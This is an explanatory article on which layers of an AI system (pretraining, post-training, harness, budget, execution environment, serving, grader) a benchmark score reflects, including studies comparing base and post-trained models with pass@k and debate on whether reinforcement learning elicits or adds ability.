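# Which layers of an AI system a single capability benchmark score reflects

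## What produces a benchmark score

A capability benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading the answers. Researchers use it to measure what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved, and developers and the press usually attribute it to a named model. Businesses use these scores to choose products, and researchers and governments use them to track how fast AI is advancing.

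It was once fairly safe to attribute a benchmark score to the model. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat rival programs at ImageNet, an image classification benchmark, and Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) dates the "deep learning revolution" from that result. The network received an image and returned a label, with few other components between it and the grader. Many current benchmarks instead test agents, systems in which a language model works through a task over many steps, running commands and reading the results. An agent's score depends on the model, but also on software, machines and limits that somebody else chose.

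### One task from start to score

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of coding agents, is a convenient example because it is unusually well documented, though the research group Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed". Its 500 tasks come from problems that the developers of 12 open-source Python projects had already fixed. One task concerns a function called kernS in SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, which crashed when a user passed it the expression (2*x)/(x-1). OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) includes the user's report and the test that decides whether a repair works. The system under test receives the report and the project's code from before the repair, and has to edit the code.

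The system acquired most of what it uses on this task long before the test. A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the very large set of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer trains the network to predict text from an enormous collection, and the network at the end of this stage is the base model. The collection includes a great deal of Python and may include the SymPy repair, since the project is public.

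Post-training is all training of the weights after pretraining. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and on preferences between answers. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and training changes its weights to make rewarded attempts more likely. To learn coding through RL, a model practises in training environments, which are simulated workspaces with tasks and an automatic grader. Developers save versions of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, and the model the public knows by name is a checkpoint the company chose to release.

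*PostTrainBench* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents try to carry out post-training themselves, gives some idea of how much post-training adds. Across its mix of tests, which includes mathematics and science questions, base models averaged 7.5% when given only the question and 18.1% when the prompt also included a few worked examples. The instruction-tuned models that served as a baseline reached 51.1%. The worked examples more than doubled the base models' score without changing their weights. Researchers call this elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has through prompting, tools, budget or light training.

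A trained model cannot fix a bug in SymPy by itself. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* explains that a model answers one prompt and stops. The model keeps no memory between calls, and it can ask for a tool but cannot run one. The harness, which many authors call a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies and runs the tools. It also supplies prompts, memory, retries and stopping rules.

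Epoch AI runs many benchmarks independently of the developers, and its *SWE-bench Verified* describes the harness it uses. The opening prompt contains the bug report, the available tools, the budget and an instruction to leave the project's tests alone. The model replies with some reasoning and an action, perhaps a command that searches the code for kernS. The harness runs the command, returns the output with a reminder of the remaining budget, and waits for the next action. This repeats until the model submits its repair or exceeds a limit. The tools are a command line and two file editors, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Harnesses can be much simpler. The main component of mini-SWE-agent, which SWE-bench (2025) uses for one of its leaderboards, has fewer than 100 lines of code and gives the model only a command line. Commercial products such as Claude Code and Codex are far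 more elaborate.

Harnesses also differ in how much of the work they do, which affects what a score can reveal. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compares three arrangements on data-handling tasks with deliberate faults. The models tied when the harness took every critical step. Differences appeared when the model had to do everything, but the weakest models could fail because they could not write out the finished records, regardless of what they had decided about the faults. In an intermediate arrangement, the harness did the mechanical work and the model decided only whether to retry or skip after a fault. This separated poor decisions about faults from failures to write out the records.

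The agent's commands all run in an execution environment, a container or virtual machine with its own files and its own memory and time limits. Epoch AI gives its containers no network access and deletes any project history from after the bug report, because a model could otherwise look up the human fix there. The system also has a test-time budget, which limits the tokens, attempts, time or money it may use on each task. A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one. Epoch AI allows 2 million tokens of new reading and writing per task, plus 20 million for rereading stored text, and reports that models almost never reach either limit.

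The grader then runs one set of tests that failed before the human repair and passed after it, and another set that passed both before and after. The agent sees neither set. In the SymPy case, the decisive test checks that kernS returns 2*x/(x-1), and the remaining tests check that the edit broke nothing else. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

Graders can be faulty too. In one task from the original SWE-bench, the bug report described a function that ignored one of its settings, but the hidden test required a warning in exact wording that the report never mentioned, so an agent could hardly have passed. OpenAI hired 93 software developers to look for such defects and, based on their labels, discarded 68.3% of the tasks they examined. It drew SWE-bench Verified from the remaining tasks, though it admits that the filter was probably too strict.

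A model that repairs kernS today may fail on a second try, so evaluators often run each task several times. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k the chance that at least one of k attempts does. For a benchmark of N tasks with n attempts at each, the usual pass@1 score is

score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ / n),

where cᵢ is the number of successful attempts at task i. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that do not run reliably on its machines, so N is 484 and a fully solved kernS task adds about 0.2 percentage points to the total.

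### Who controls each layer

The layers belong to different parties and change at different times. In the table, "serving" means the computers and software a company uses to host the model for others, and "open" weights are weights a developer has published for download.

| Layer | Who controls it | Does it change the weights? | Can it change after release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Developer | Yes, it produces the base model | Only with a new model |
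| Post-training and its training environments | Developer, or anyone if the weights are open | Yes | Yes, with a new checkpoint |
| Harness | Product maker or evaluator | No | Yes, at any time |
| Test-time budget | Evaluator, within the product's limits | No | Yes, from run to run |
| Execution environment | Evaluator | No | Yes, from run to run |
| Serving | Hosting company | Not by training, though a host may store them less precisely | Yes, at any time |
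| Tasks and grader | Benchmark's maintainers and evaluator | No | Yes, with a new benchmark version |
| Deployment feedback | Users supply it, the developer decides how to use it | Only if the developer trains on it | It mostly arrives after release |

How a model is served also affects its score, though this is easy to overlook. In a newsletter on how benchmarks go wrong, Epoch AI found that open models' scores could vary considerably between hosting companies, because some hosts cut answers short or returned errors. One host never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so three different effort settings gave the same result.

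The test itself may also change from one year to the next. Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks carried out on a computer's command line, dropped 8 tasks, corrected 19 and gave agents a flat eight-hour limit. Terminal-Bench's version numbers now show whether a change requires running the agents again, only regrading their old work, or neither. In February 2026, Epoch AI changed its harness, execution environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified at the same time, and the models it retested did significantly better. The results therefore don't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

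Deployment feedback means signals from real users, such as accepted edits or votes, that a developer uses to improve the system. Training on these signals changes the weights and produces a new checkpoint, while rewriting prompts or tools in response changes the harness but not the weights. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Code began with quick revisions based on comments from employees and outside users, and that tests on live users still guide its development. A product tested twice on the same benchmark under the same name may therefore be a somewhat different system the second time.

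### Changing one layer and holding the rest

To find out what a layer contributes, researchers change it and keep everything else fixed. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* ran an earlier version of Terminal-Bench with the same Claude model, harness and tasks, and changed only how strictly the containers limited memory and processing power. The six settings ranged from killing any container that exceeded the recommended resources to having no cap. The model scored 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest setting.

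With up to about three times the recommended resources, fewer containers crashed, but the success rate stayed within the noise because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that, the agent solved additional tasks because it could install large software packages and run heavy computations that tighter limits had ruled out. The experiment shows that computing resources alone can shift a score by more than the gap between adjacent models on many leaderboards. The 6-point shift may not be typical. A similar experiment on SWE-bench, where tasks need less memory, moved the score by about 1.5 points.

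Anthropic also noticed that on one statistics task, some models begin by installing a standard set of packages, which uses up a small container's memory before they have written any code of their own. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need little memory. A generous memory limit therefore helps the first group far more. This is an interaction, meaning that part of the result depends on the particular combination of model and memory limit.

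Interactions complicate any comparison of models. Take two invented models and two invented harnesses. Model A scores 50% in the first harness and 60% in the second, and model B scores 55% and 52%. B wins in the first harness and A in the second. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, split the variance in a grid like this into three parts:

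total variance = variance between model averages + variance between harness averages + interaction.

With the invented numbers, the models' averages account for about 4% of the variance in scores, the harnesses' averages for 22%, and the interaction between model and harness for 74%. Which model is better therefore depends on the harness. Real results need not be so extreme, but harness effects can be large. *Doc2Harness* (2026) cites a controlled benchmark in which the choice of harness changed scores by 27.4 points and the choice of model by 29.4.

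Zhang and colleagues accept two designs as valid. An evaluator can run every model in one fixed harness, which gives a ranking that holds for that harness. Or the evaluator can run every model in every harness, a factorial design that takes more runs but measures the interaction between model and harness.

Neither is easy to do with the leading commercial models. Their developers mostly keep the weights closed and sell access to the finished system, so outsiders cannot test the base model or apply different post-training to it. Outsiders also don't know the training data, and a model that has seen material close to the test has an advantage. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, treats this advantage as a threat to the rankings themselves. The harness is also hard to separate from the model, because companies build products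 like Claude Code and Codex around their own models. Moving a model into a common harness may take away tools it learned to use, while tuning a harness to each model risks fitting the harness to the test. Some products also adjust the model's reasoning effort automatically, as Epoch AI's *Terminal-Bench* points out, so an evaluator cannot hold it fixed.

### Three questions people ask of a score

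The layers that should stay fixed depend on what the reader wants to know. A plain, shared harness is usually enough to show which model is better. SWE-bench, for example, keeps a separate leaderboard on which every model runs in mini-SWE-agent. Its full leaderboard compares whole systems, some of which make several attempts and then choose among them.

A company deciding whether to buy a coding assistant needs to know how well the product will work for its own staff. The relevant test uses the product as sold, with its own harness and ordinary limits, on work like the company's. A high score in a research harness that the company will never use is weak evidence of how well the product will do that work.

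Safety researchers often want to know the most a model could be made to do. They have reason to improve the prompts, add tools and raise the budget, because a poor setup would hide an ability that a more determined user might bring out. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to do this tuning on one set of tasks and report results on another, since a setup fitted to particular questions may exaggerate the model's ability. Even a careful result is only a lower bound on that ability, because someone may later find a better harness.

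These aims conflict. Holding prompts constant helps a comparison, but the NAAIMES guidance notes that an evaluator learns little about what a model could do from a prompt that suits it badly. The guidance deals mainly with tests simpler than agent tasks, though it says much of its advice should apply to those too. Zhang and colleagues argue that a published agent score, as currently reported, is well defined only as a property of the whole agent. That seems right for scores from undisclosed harnesses, but it would be too strong for a locked-harness ranking, which does compare models under a stated condition.

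### Whether the test measures what its name claims

A score can be credited to the right layers and still mislead about the ability being tested. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. The idea comes from psychological testing, where nobody can observe traits such as personality directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies it to benchmarks by separating the phenomenon of interest from the task and metric used to measure it. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

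A review of 445 language-model benchmarks found that 53.4% of the articles offered evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth required a particular output format, which can be hard for a model, so an answer marked wrong may reflect bad formatting rather than bad reasoning. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, had already objected to treating any finite collection of tasks as a measure of general ability. Comparing benchmarks provides a partial check, because tests of the same ability should agree with one another more than with tests of different abilities, a standard that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) traces to a 1955 psychology paper.

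SWE-bench Verified measures whether a system can fix known problems in 12 Python projects well enough to pass the projects' tests. The score is useful evidence about software engineering, but the tests don't cover other parts of the job, such as deciding what to build and keeping the code readable for colleagues.

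## Base models and their post-trained versions on the same agent tasks

Developers of open models often publish both a base model and a version post-trained for use as an assistant or agent. Both have had the same pretraining, so testing them on the same tasks gives some idea of what post-training contributes. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 such pairs on three tool-use benchmarks. The post-trained models generally did far better with one attempt per task. With 128 attempts per task, the base model solved more tasks than its post-trained version in 26 of the 42 comparisons.

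### How the comparison worked

The pairs come from Google's Gemma 4, Mistral's Ministral 3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3.5. The models range from about 3 billion to 35 billion parameters, which are the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. The number before the "B" in a name like gemma-4-31B is the parameter count in billions. These models are small compared with the leading commercial ones.

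Each model attempted every task 128 times. On BFCL, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a model calls functions over several turns of conversation, and a checker compares the final state of a simulated environment with the correct one. The BFCL results cover 200 tasks from one of four categories, and Oh and colleagues warn that the comparison between base and post-trained models can reverse between categories. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, the model searches and clicks until it buys something, and the researchers counted a purchase as a success only if it fully matched the request. ACEBench tests tool use in English and Chinese, but only 20 of the 770 ACEBench tasks in the study are multi-turn agent tasks, so it is the weakest of the three as a test of agents.

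Some of the post-trained models have a thinking mode, in which they write out long reasoning before they act. The researchers turned it off, partly because other models in the study lack it. They also measured the budget in attempts rather than tokens, so long reasoning would have given the post-trained models more computation per attempt. With thinking mode off, the scores probably understate the performance that users of those models get. When the researchers turned it on for gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on BFCL, the post-trained models improved, but the base models still caught up after many attempts.

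The study cannot isolate the effect of RL, because the developers have not fully disclosed their post-training recipes, which may combine example answers, preference training and RL in any proportion. A difference between a base model and its post-trained version reflects everything that happened after pretraining.

### A harness for models that cannot call tools

A base model continues whatever text it receives. The standard software for these benchmarks requires a marker for the end of the model's turn and a fixed format for requesting a tool, and a base model has neither. Oh and colleagues wrote a light harness so that base models could attempt the tasks. It presents each tool as a Python function with a short description, specifies JSON for tool calls, and labels the user's messages, the model's replies and the tools' output. It also stops the model when it starts to write the next user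 message or tool result, which it would otherwise generate itself. The prompt explains the format but contains no solved tasks.

To measure the harness's effect, the researchers ran eight of the pairs with and without it, at 32 attempts per task. Without it, the base models used the chat format and tool-call parser of their post-trained versions. The harness raised the base models' average pass@1 on BFCL from 5.59% to 15.63%, and their pass@32 from 15.19% to 49.13%. Six of the eight base models had scored zero on BFCL without it. The harness made little difference on ACEBench, where the base models could already complete tasks without it.

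The table gives the averages for all four combinations of model and interface, with pass@1 first and pass@32 second.

| Benchmark | Base, standard interface | Base, light harness | Post-trained, standard interface | Post-trained, light harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL | 5.6% / 15.2% | 15.6% / 49.1% | 42.8% / 61.9% | 16.3% / 37.1% |
| WebShop | 6.3% / 39.5% | 9.7% / 49.2% | 27.2% / 51.8% | 18.3% / 48.2% |
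| ACEBench | 44.2% / 89.2% | 42.6% / 87.7% | 76.2% / 87.4% | 53.3% / 84.4% |

The light harness raised the base models' BFCL scores but sharply lowered those of the post-trained models, an interaction of the kind described in the previous section. For gemma-4-31B, the effect is so large that an evaluator using one harness for both models could have reported either as far better. In the standard interface, the base model scored 0% on one attempt at BFCL and the post-trained model scored 78.0%. In the light harness, the base model scored 32.8% and the post-trained model scored 7.5%.

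For the main results, the researchers gave base models the light harness and post-trained models the standard interface. This is reasonable for testing what each can do in a setting that suits it, but it means each pair differs in two layers, post-training and interface. The choice of interface affects some findings but not others. On WebShop, the gemma-4-31B base model solved 78.4% of tasks within 32 attempts, while the post-trained model solved 52.0% in the standard interface and 54.4% in the light harness. On ACEBench, Qwen2.5-32B's base model reached 90.4% in the light harness, which was higher than its post-trained version's 87.6% in the standard interface but lower than the 93.7% that version reached in the light harness.

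### One attempt and many attempts

Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. Researchers usually estimate pass@k from these counts as

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. If a model succeeds once in 128 attempts, its pass@1 on that task is 0.8%, its pass@64 is 50% and its pass@128 is 100%. The benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks.

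If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each task on any attempt. Its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@20 is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Suppose also that its post-trained version always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half, so it scores 50% on both measures. The post-trained model then has the higher pass@k for up to six attempts, and the base model has the higher pass@k from seven attempts on.

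On WebShop, gemma-4-31B behaved much like this. The base model succeeded on about 18% of single attempts and the post-trained model on about 40%. The base model drew level at around three attempts, and by 128 it had solved 87.6% of the tasks, against 56.0% for the post-trained model. Oh and colleagues sorted the tasks by whether the model solved them on all 128 attempts, on some or on none:

| gemma-4-31B | Always solved | Sometimes solved | Never solved |
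|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, base | 0.0% | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| WebShop, post-trained | 26.0% | 30.0% | 44.0% |
| BFCL, base | 0.0% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| BFCL, post-trained | 74.0% | 9.5% | 16.5% |
| ACEBench, base | 0.4% | 93.8% | 5.8% |
| ACEBench, post-trained | 84.9% | 6.5% | 8.6% |

Post-training turned most of the uncertain tasks into either reliable successes or consistent failures. On BFCL and ACEBench, the great majority became reliable successes. On WebShop, by contrast, a third of all tasks went from solved at least once to never solved, and only 1.4% went the other way. "Never solved" here means not solved in 128 attempts, so a task that a model solves once in a thousand tries would usually count as never solved.

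Averaged across model families and all three benchmarks, the largest base models overtook their post-trained versions at about 22 attempts, while the smallest never did. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma base model, for example, had not caught up on WebShop after 128 attempts. Post-training seems to have given the small models basic skills they lacked, such as writing a well-formed tool call. Ministral-3-3B's base model failed every attempt at 76.0% of BFCL tasks, and post-training cut that share to 38.5%.

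The right metric depends on whether failed attempts can be discarded. A high pass@128 is valuable to a mathematician whose automatic proof checker can pick out one correct proof from 128 attempts. But most uses of agents, such as buying a product, require the model to succeed the first time, and often every time. The base models were very bad at this, and there were almost no tasks they solved on all 128 attempts.

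Part of the difference also comes from how the evaluator samples from the model. Temperature controls how often a model picks less likely tokens. Raising it for the post-trained models usually improved their scores over many attempts but never their pass@1, and the post-trained gemma-4-31B's scores hardly changed.

### What the sharpening tax measures

Researchers call the move towards a few favoured behaviours sharpening. Oh and colleagues propose a single number for its effect, which they call the sharpening tax. For a budget of K attempts they first add up how far pass@k still has to climb at each earlier point:

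A(K) = Σ (pass@K − pass@k), for k from 1 to K − 1.

This equals the average number of failed attempts before a first success, where a task that the model solves immediately, or not at all within K attempts, counts as zero. They then scale it by the number of attempts and by the share of first attempts that fail:

S(K) = A(K) / [(K − 1) × (1 − pass@1)].

The tax is S(K) for the base model minus S(K) for the post-trained model. In the invented example with K = 20, the base model's A is about 5.5 and its S is about 0.32. The post-trained model gains nothing from retries, so its S is zero and the tax is about 0.32.

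The tax measures how much more the base model's results depend on retries than the post-trained model's do. Despite the name, a high tax doesn't necessarily mean that the post-trained model has lost solutions, since it may instead find them on the first attempt. Suppose the invented post-trained model always solved 95% of the tasks instead of half. It would beat the base model at every budget up to 20 attempts, but the tax would still be 0.32 because retries still wouldn't help it.

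The real results contain cases like this. The post-trained gemma-4-12B solved 74.0% of BFCL tasks within 128 attempts and its base model only 47.0%, yet the tax is positive. Across all 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark, the scaled tax at 128 attempts is positive in 36, but the base model solves more tasks in only 26. In 18 of those 26, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The post-trained model is ahead with an interval that excludes zero in 13 combinations, and the interval includes zero in the remaining 11. Base models do have an advantage on many tasks, especially in WebShop, but counting positive taxes overstates how general it is.

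Estimating the tax takes few attempts, which may be its main advantage. Values from 8 attempts on half of the tasks predicted the ranking at 32 attempts on the other half with a rank correlation of 0.85. Anyone reporting the tax should also give pass@1 and pass@K for both models, so that readers can tell solutions that were lost from solutions found in fewer attempts.

### The dispute over reinforcement learning

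The study bears on a debate over whether RL gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The best-known evidence for the second view, which treats RL as elicitation, is *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen et al., 2025). It compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The RL models did better with one attempt, but the base models had overtaken them by 256. On the elicitation view, RL had made the models favor some solutions they could already produce and produce some rare ones even less often. Other researchers objected that pass@k was the wrong measure, or that the RL had not run for long enough.

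Oh and colleagues extend the pattern from mathematics and code to tools. Their 14 pairs cannot isolate the effect of RL, but a smaller experiment in the same study tests it more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already post-trained model, on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Standard RL raised pass@1 from 20.7% to 46.5% and lowered pass@128 from 76.6% to 55.0%. They then used a higher temperature during training on tasks the model kept failing and a lower one on tasks it had mastered. Pass@1 rose further, to 61.1%, and pass@128 recovered to 69.7%. The test had only 64 tasks and the uncertainty ranges for the two pass@128 results overlap, but the same change helped in a second game. At least some of the narrowing seems to be an avoidable result of how developers run RL.

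### Lucky guesses, cut-off answers and chance

Luck might explain why the curves cross. Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model gets credit for a correct number that it reached through bad reasoning. This hardly matters with one attempt but can matter a lot over hundreds, because pass@k requires only one correct answer. Answers on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would be right 0.1% of the time on one attempt, but it would get the answer at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Base models produce more varied answers than RL models, so luck is likely to raise their scores more.

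This was one reason Oh and colleagues used agent tasks, where a model has to bring about the right state through a series of actions. A model is much less likely to succeed at these by luck, but it can still buy the right product for a poor reason, and nobody read all the successful attempts to check for this.

Token limits can also distort the comparison, because an answer that runs past the limit counts as wrong and models before RL tend to run longer. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) compared the RL-trained model DeepScaleR-1.5B with its starting model on the same 1,000 problems under three limits. The 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the starting model's answers and 12.2% of DeepScaleR's, and the pass@k curves did not cross. At 16,000 tokens they crossed, but not by enough to rule out chance. At 32,000, where few answers were cut off, the crossover was statistically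 supported. On programming problems, a limit of only 2,000 tokens had the opposite effect and put two RL models behind their starting model at every number of attempts.

Separate error bars at each value of k also cannot establish that two pass@k curves cross, because estimates for neighbouring values reuse the same attempts. Yang requires evidence, on the same problems, that the RL model is ahead at some smaller number of attempts and behind at some larger one, with the overall error rate controlled across the whole curve. Of nine public RL checkpoints tested at ordinary token limits, only one met this standard, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for having run several tests. Yue and colleagues had used that checkpoint and three of the others as evidence. The curves visibly crossed for all four, including the three that did not meet the standard.

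The crossovers could still be real despite these failures, because for one of the models, a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts per problem had only a 14% chance of confirming a crossover of the size Yang estimated. A cleaner test used 1,060 competition problems and a limit of 32,768 tokens. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters did cross their starting model, leading it by 7.6 and 11.4 points on the first attempt and trailing it by about 2 points after 128 attempts. The results didn't support a loss for two models with 7 billion parameters.

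The losses came from 2% to 3% of the problems the starting model could solve. On these, the RL model gave the same wrong answer nearly every time. On each of two AIME problems, the starting model had succeeded in 14 of 128 attempts. After RL, the model solved one of them 105 times and never solved the other. This resembles the agent study's split between tasks that were always solved and tasks that were never solved, though on a much smaller scale.

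### Evidence for elicitation

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, found 29 problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most likely next token but got right after RL. When the original model tried each problem 64 times, it solved 23.5% on an average single attempt, 78% within 8 attempts and all 29 within 64. The original model could therefore already produce these solutions, and RL made it do so reliably.

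The result is clean, but the problems were easy. A model that already succeeds on nearly a quarter of its attempts plainly has the ability in some form, and the 29 cases provide little evidence about problems on which the starting model fails hundreds of times.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated answers to AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base, but substituted the RL-trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. The base model alone scored 10.0%, the RL model 19.3% and the mixture 18.4%, so the substitutions produced about nine tenths of the RL model's gain. Just forcing the base model to open with "Alright", the RL model's habitual first word, raised its score to 13.2%. Over 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%.

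This partly supports elicitation, since the base model could complete a solution once it was steered at a few points. But a sampling method that favoured responses to which the base model already assigned high probability brought no consistent gain on AIME. The useful choices had to come from the RL model, so RL had contributed something specific, even if only a few decisions per answer. The mixture also has to run both models at every step.

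### Evidence for new ability

One would most expect RL to add something on tasks that take several dependent steps. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, an agent has to look up the director before it can search for the nationality. An agent allowed only one search cannot do both, however many attempts it gets. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) therefore limited both the number of attempts, k, and the number of interactions with the search tool in each attempt, T. For each T, they estimated pass@k from 64 attempts, using the usual formula.

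With up to five interactions, the RL agent solved 81 of 100 two-step questions at least once and the starting model solved 77. A third model, trained to imitate worked examples of the same 200 training problems, solved 73. On questions that needed two independent searches, the RL and imitation models did about equally well, and on mathematics without tools the RL agent and its starting model tied at 84. The two-step result is the reverse of the sharpening pattern, because the RL agent and its starting model performed nearly the same on one attempt and the gap between them widened with more attempts.

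The evidence is weaker than the contrast with earlier work suggests. The RL agent correctly answered five two-step questions that the starting model got wrong, and got one wrong that the starting model had answered correctly. If training had made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 22% of the time. The comparison with imitation is stronger, at nine questions to one. Also, the starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had already been post-trained, so the experiment cannot show what RL adds to a base model.

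Larger gains come from a method that changes what the model trains on. In a common form of RL, a model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training rewards those that did better than the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem, so the hardest problems have no effect on training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) used 256 attempts to find problems at or just beyond the limit of what a model could solve. They trained the model on a teacher's worked solutions to 20 of these, then ran RL, and repeated the cycle three times.

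The curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points across five starting models and three mathematics benchmarks, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. After the curriculum, the models could solve 226 of the 538 problems they had previously failed on all 256 attempts, but they could no longer solve 38 that they had solved before. This is good evidence that post-training can extend the range of problems a model can solve, but the gain can't be attributed to RL alone, because a teacher supplied solutions at the edge of the model's ability. Several of the starting models had also already been post-trained.

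The role of worked examples is unsettled. In Zhai and colleagues' search tasks, imitation narrowed the range of questions an agent could solve and RL widened it. Yang found the opposite in mathematics. Models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with four versions of RL fell behind the original at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, while a model trained on example answers stayed ahead throughout. The two studies used different tasks, examples and starting models, so neither result supports a general rule about RL or imitation.

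Some of the disagreement is about what counts as having an ability. Zhai and colleagues define an agent's capability boundary as the problems it would solve at least once given unlimited attempts. Taken literally, this makes almost every problem solvable, because a language model usually gives even very unlikely text some probability. A more useful measure is accessible support, the solutions a model reaches with reasonable probability within a stated budget. If a model solves a problem on 1% of attempts, it has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts, so the problem is accessible at that budget. If it solves the problem on 0.01% of attempts, the chance is only 2.5%.

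By that standard, the 29 GSM8K problems were accessible before RL, and the 226 competition problems became accessible only after the curriculum. With 128 attempts, the post-trained gemma-4-31B lost access to a third of WebShop, but with one attempt it gained access to much of it. The claims that RL creates ability and that RL only elicits it can both be true of the same model at different numbers of attempts.

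### Missing formats and mathematics

A base model's score also depends on the required answer format. The six base models that scored zero on BFCL failed because they did not write tool calls in a format the software could read. A mathematics test usually requires only a boxed final answer at the end of ordinary text, and pretraining data contains a lot of mathematics written in a similar way.

In two reported comparisons, base models came much closer to their post-trained versions when both had many attempts. In Cai and colleagues' results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B solved 17.7% on the first attempt and the instruction-tuned version solved 49.8%. With 256 attempts, they reached 94.1% and 95.4%. Yang reports a similar result for the larger Qwen2.5-32B. An RL-trained version led the base model by 14.8 points with one attempt. With 128 attempts,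 the base model was 2.1 points ahead, but that margin is too small to establish that it had overtaken the RL-trained version. Post-training still makes a large difference when models get only one attempt, as it did in PostTrainBench.

Format can matter in mathematics too. In Yang's tests, the small base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers within the token limit, and its RL-trained versions scored higher at every number of attempts up to 128. Du and colleagues graded the same answers twice, once strictly and once ignoring the required format. Brief RL training of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the number of correct answers changed much less, because the model had mostly learned to use the required format. Only much longer training clearly raised the share of correct answers regardless of format, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

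When a base model scores zero, an evaluator should read some of its outputs before judging its ability. If the outputs contain correct answers in the wrong form, a different interface or a little fine-tuning may be enough to recover them.

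## Giving every model the same preparation before the test

Many developers now put instructions, worked questions and other test-like material into the pretraining data, some much more than others. Two base models with the same score may therefore have had very different amounts of practice, even though neither has had any post-training. Moritz Hardt's research group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems calls such practice "training on the test task" and proposes giving every model the same practice before comparing them.

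Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean any training that draws on knowledge of the test tasks. A developer may add instruction examples to the pretraining data, or rewrite documents as questions and answers. Some developers also try several mixtures of pretraining data and keep the one with the best benchmark scores. None of this requires seeing the test questions. Leaked test answers are a separate problem, which OpenAI cited in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) when it dropped that benchmark. Researchers agree that nobody should train on the test itself, but Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

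### The lead of newer models

The study tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters on GSM8K and on MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers divided the models into those from before and after November 2023, because developers' technical reports began to mention these practices around then. Moving the date by a few months did not change the findings.

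Newer models often use more computing power, so the researchers compared models at equal pretraining compute. They estimated this as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, and fitted the equation

score = r + α × max(0, log C − log C₀) + θ × N.

Here r is the score from random guessing, C is the model's pretraining compute, C₀ is the compute at which scores start to rise above guessing, and α is the slope of that rise. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the average lead of newer models at equal compute. That lead was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

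The researchers then fine-tuned all the models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. They used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on both benchmarks and was no longer statistically significant. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning than newer ones, and some that had scored no better than chance made double-digit improvements.

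Even after this much fine-tuning, models with more pretraining compute still scored higher. The equation also fitted better, accounting for 99% of the variance in MMLU scores, up from 94%.

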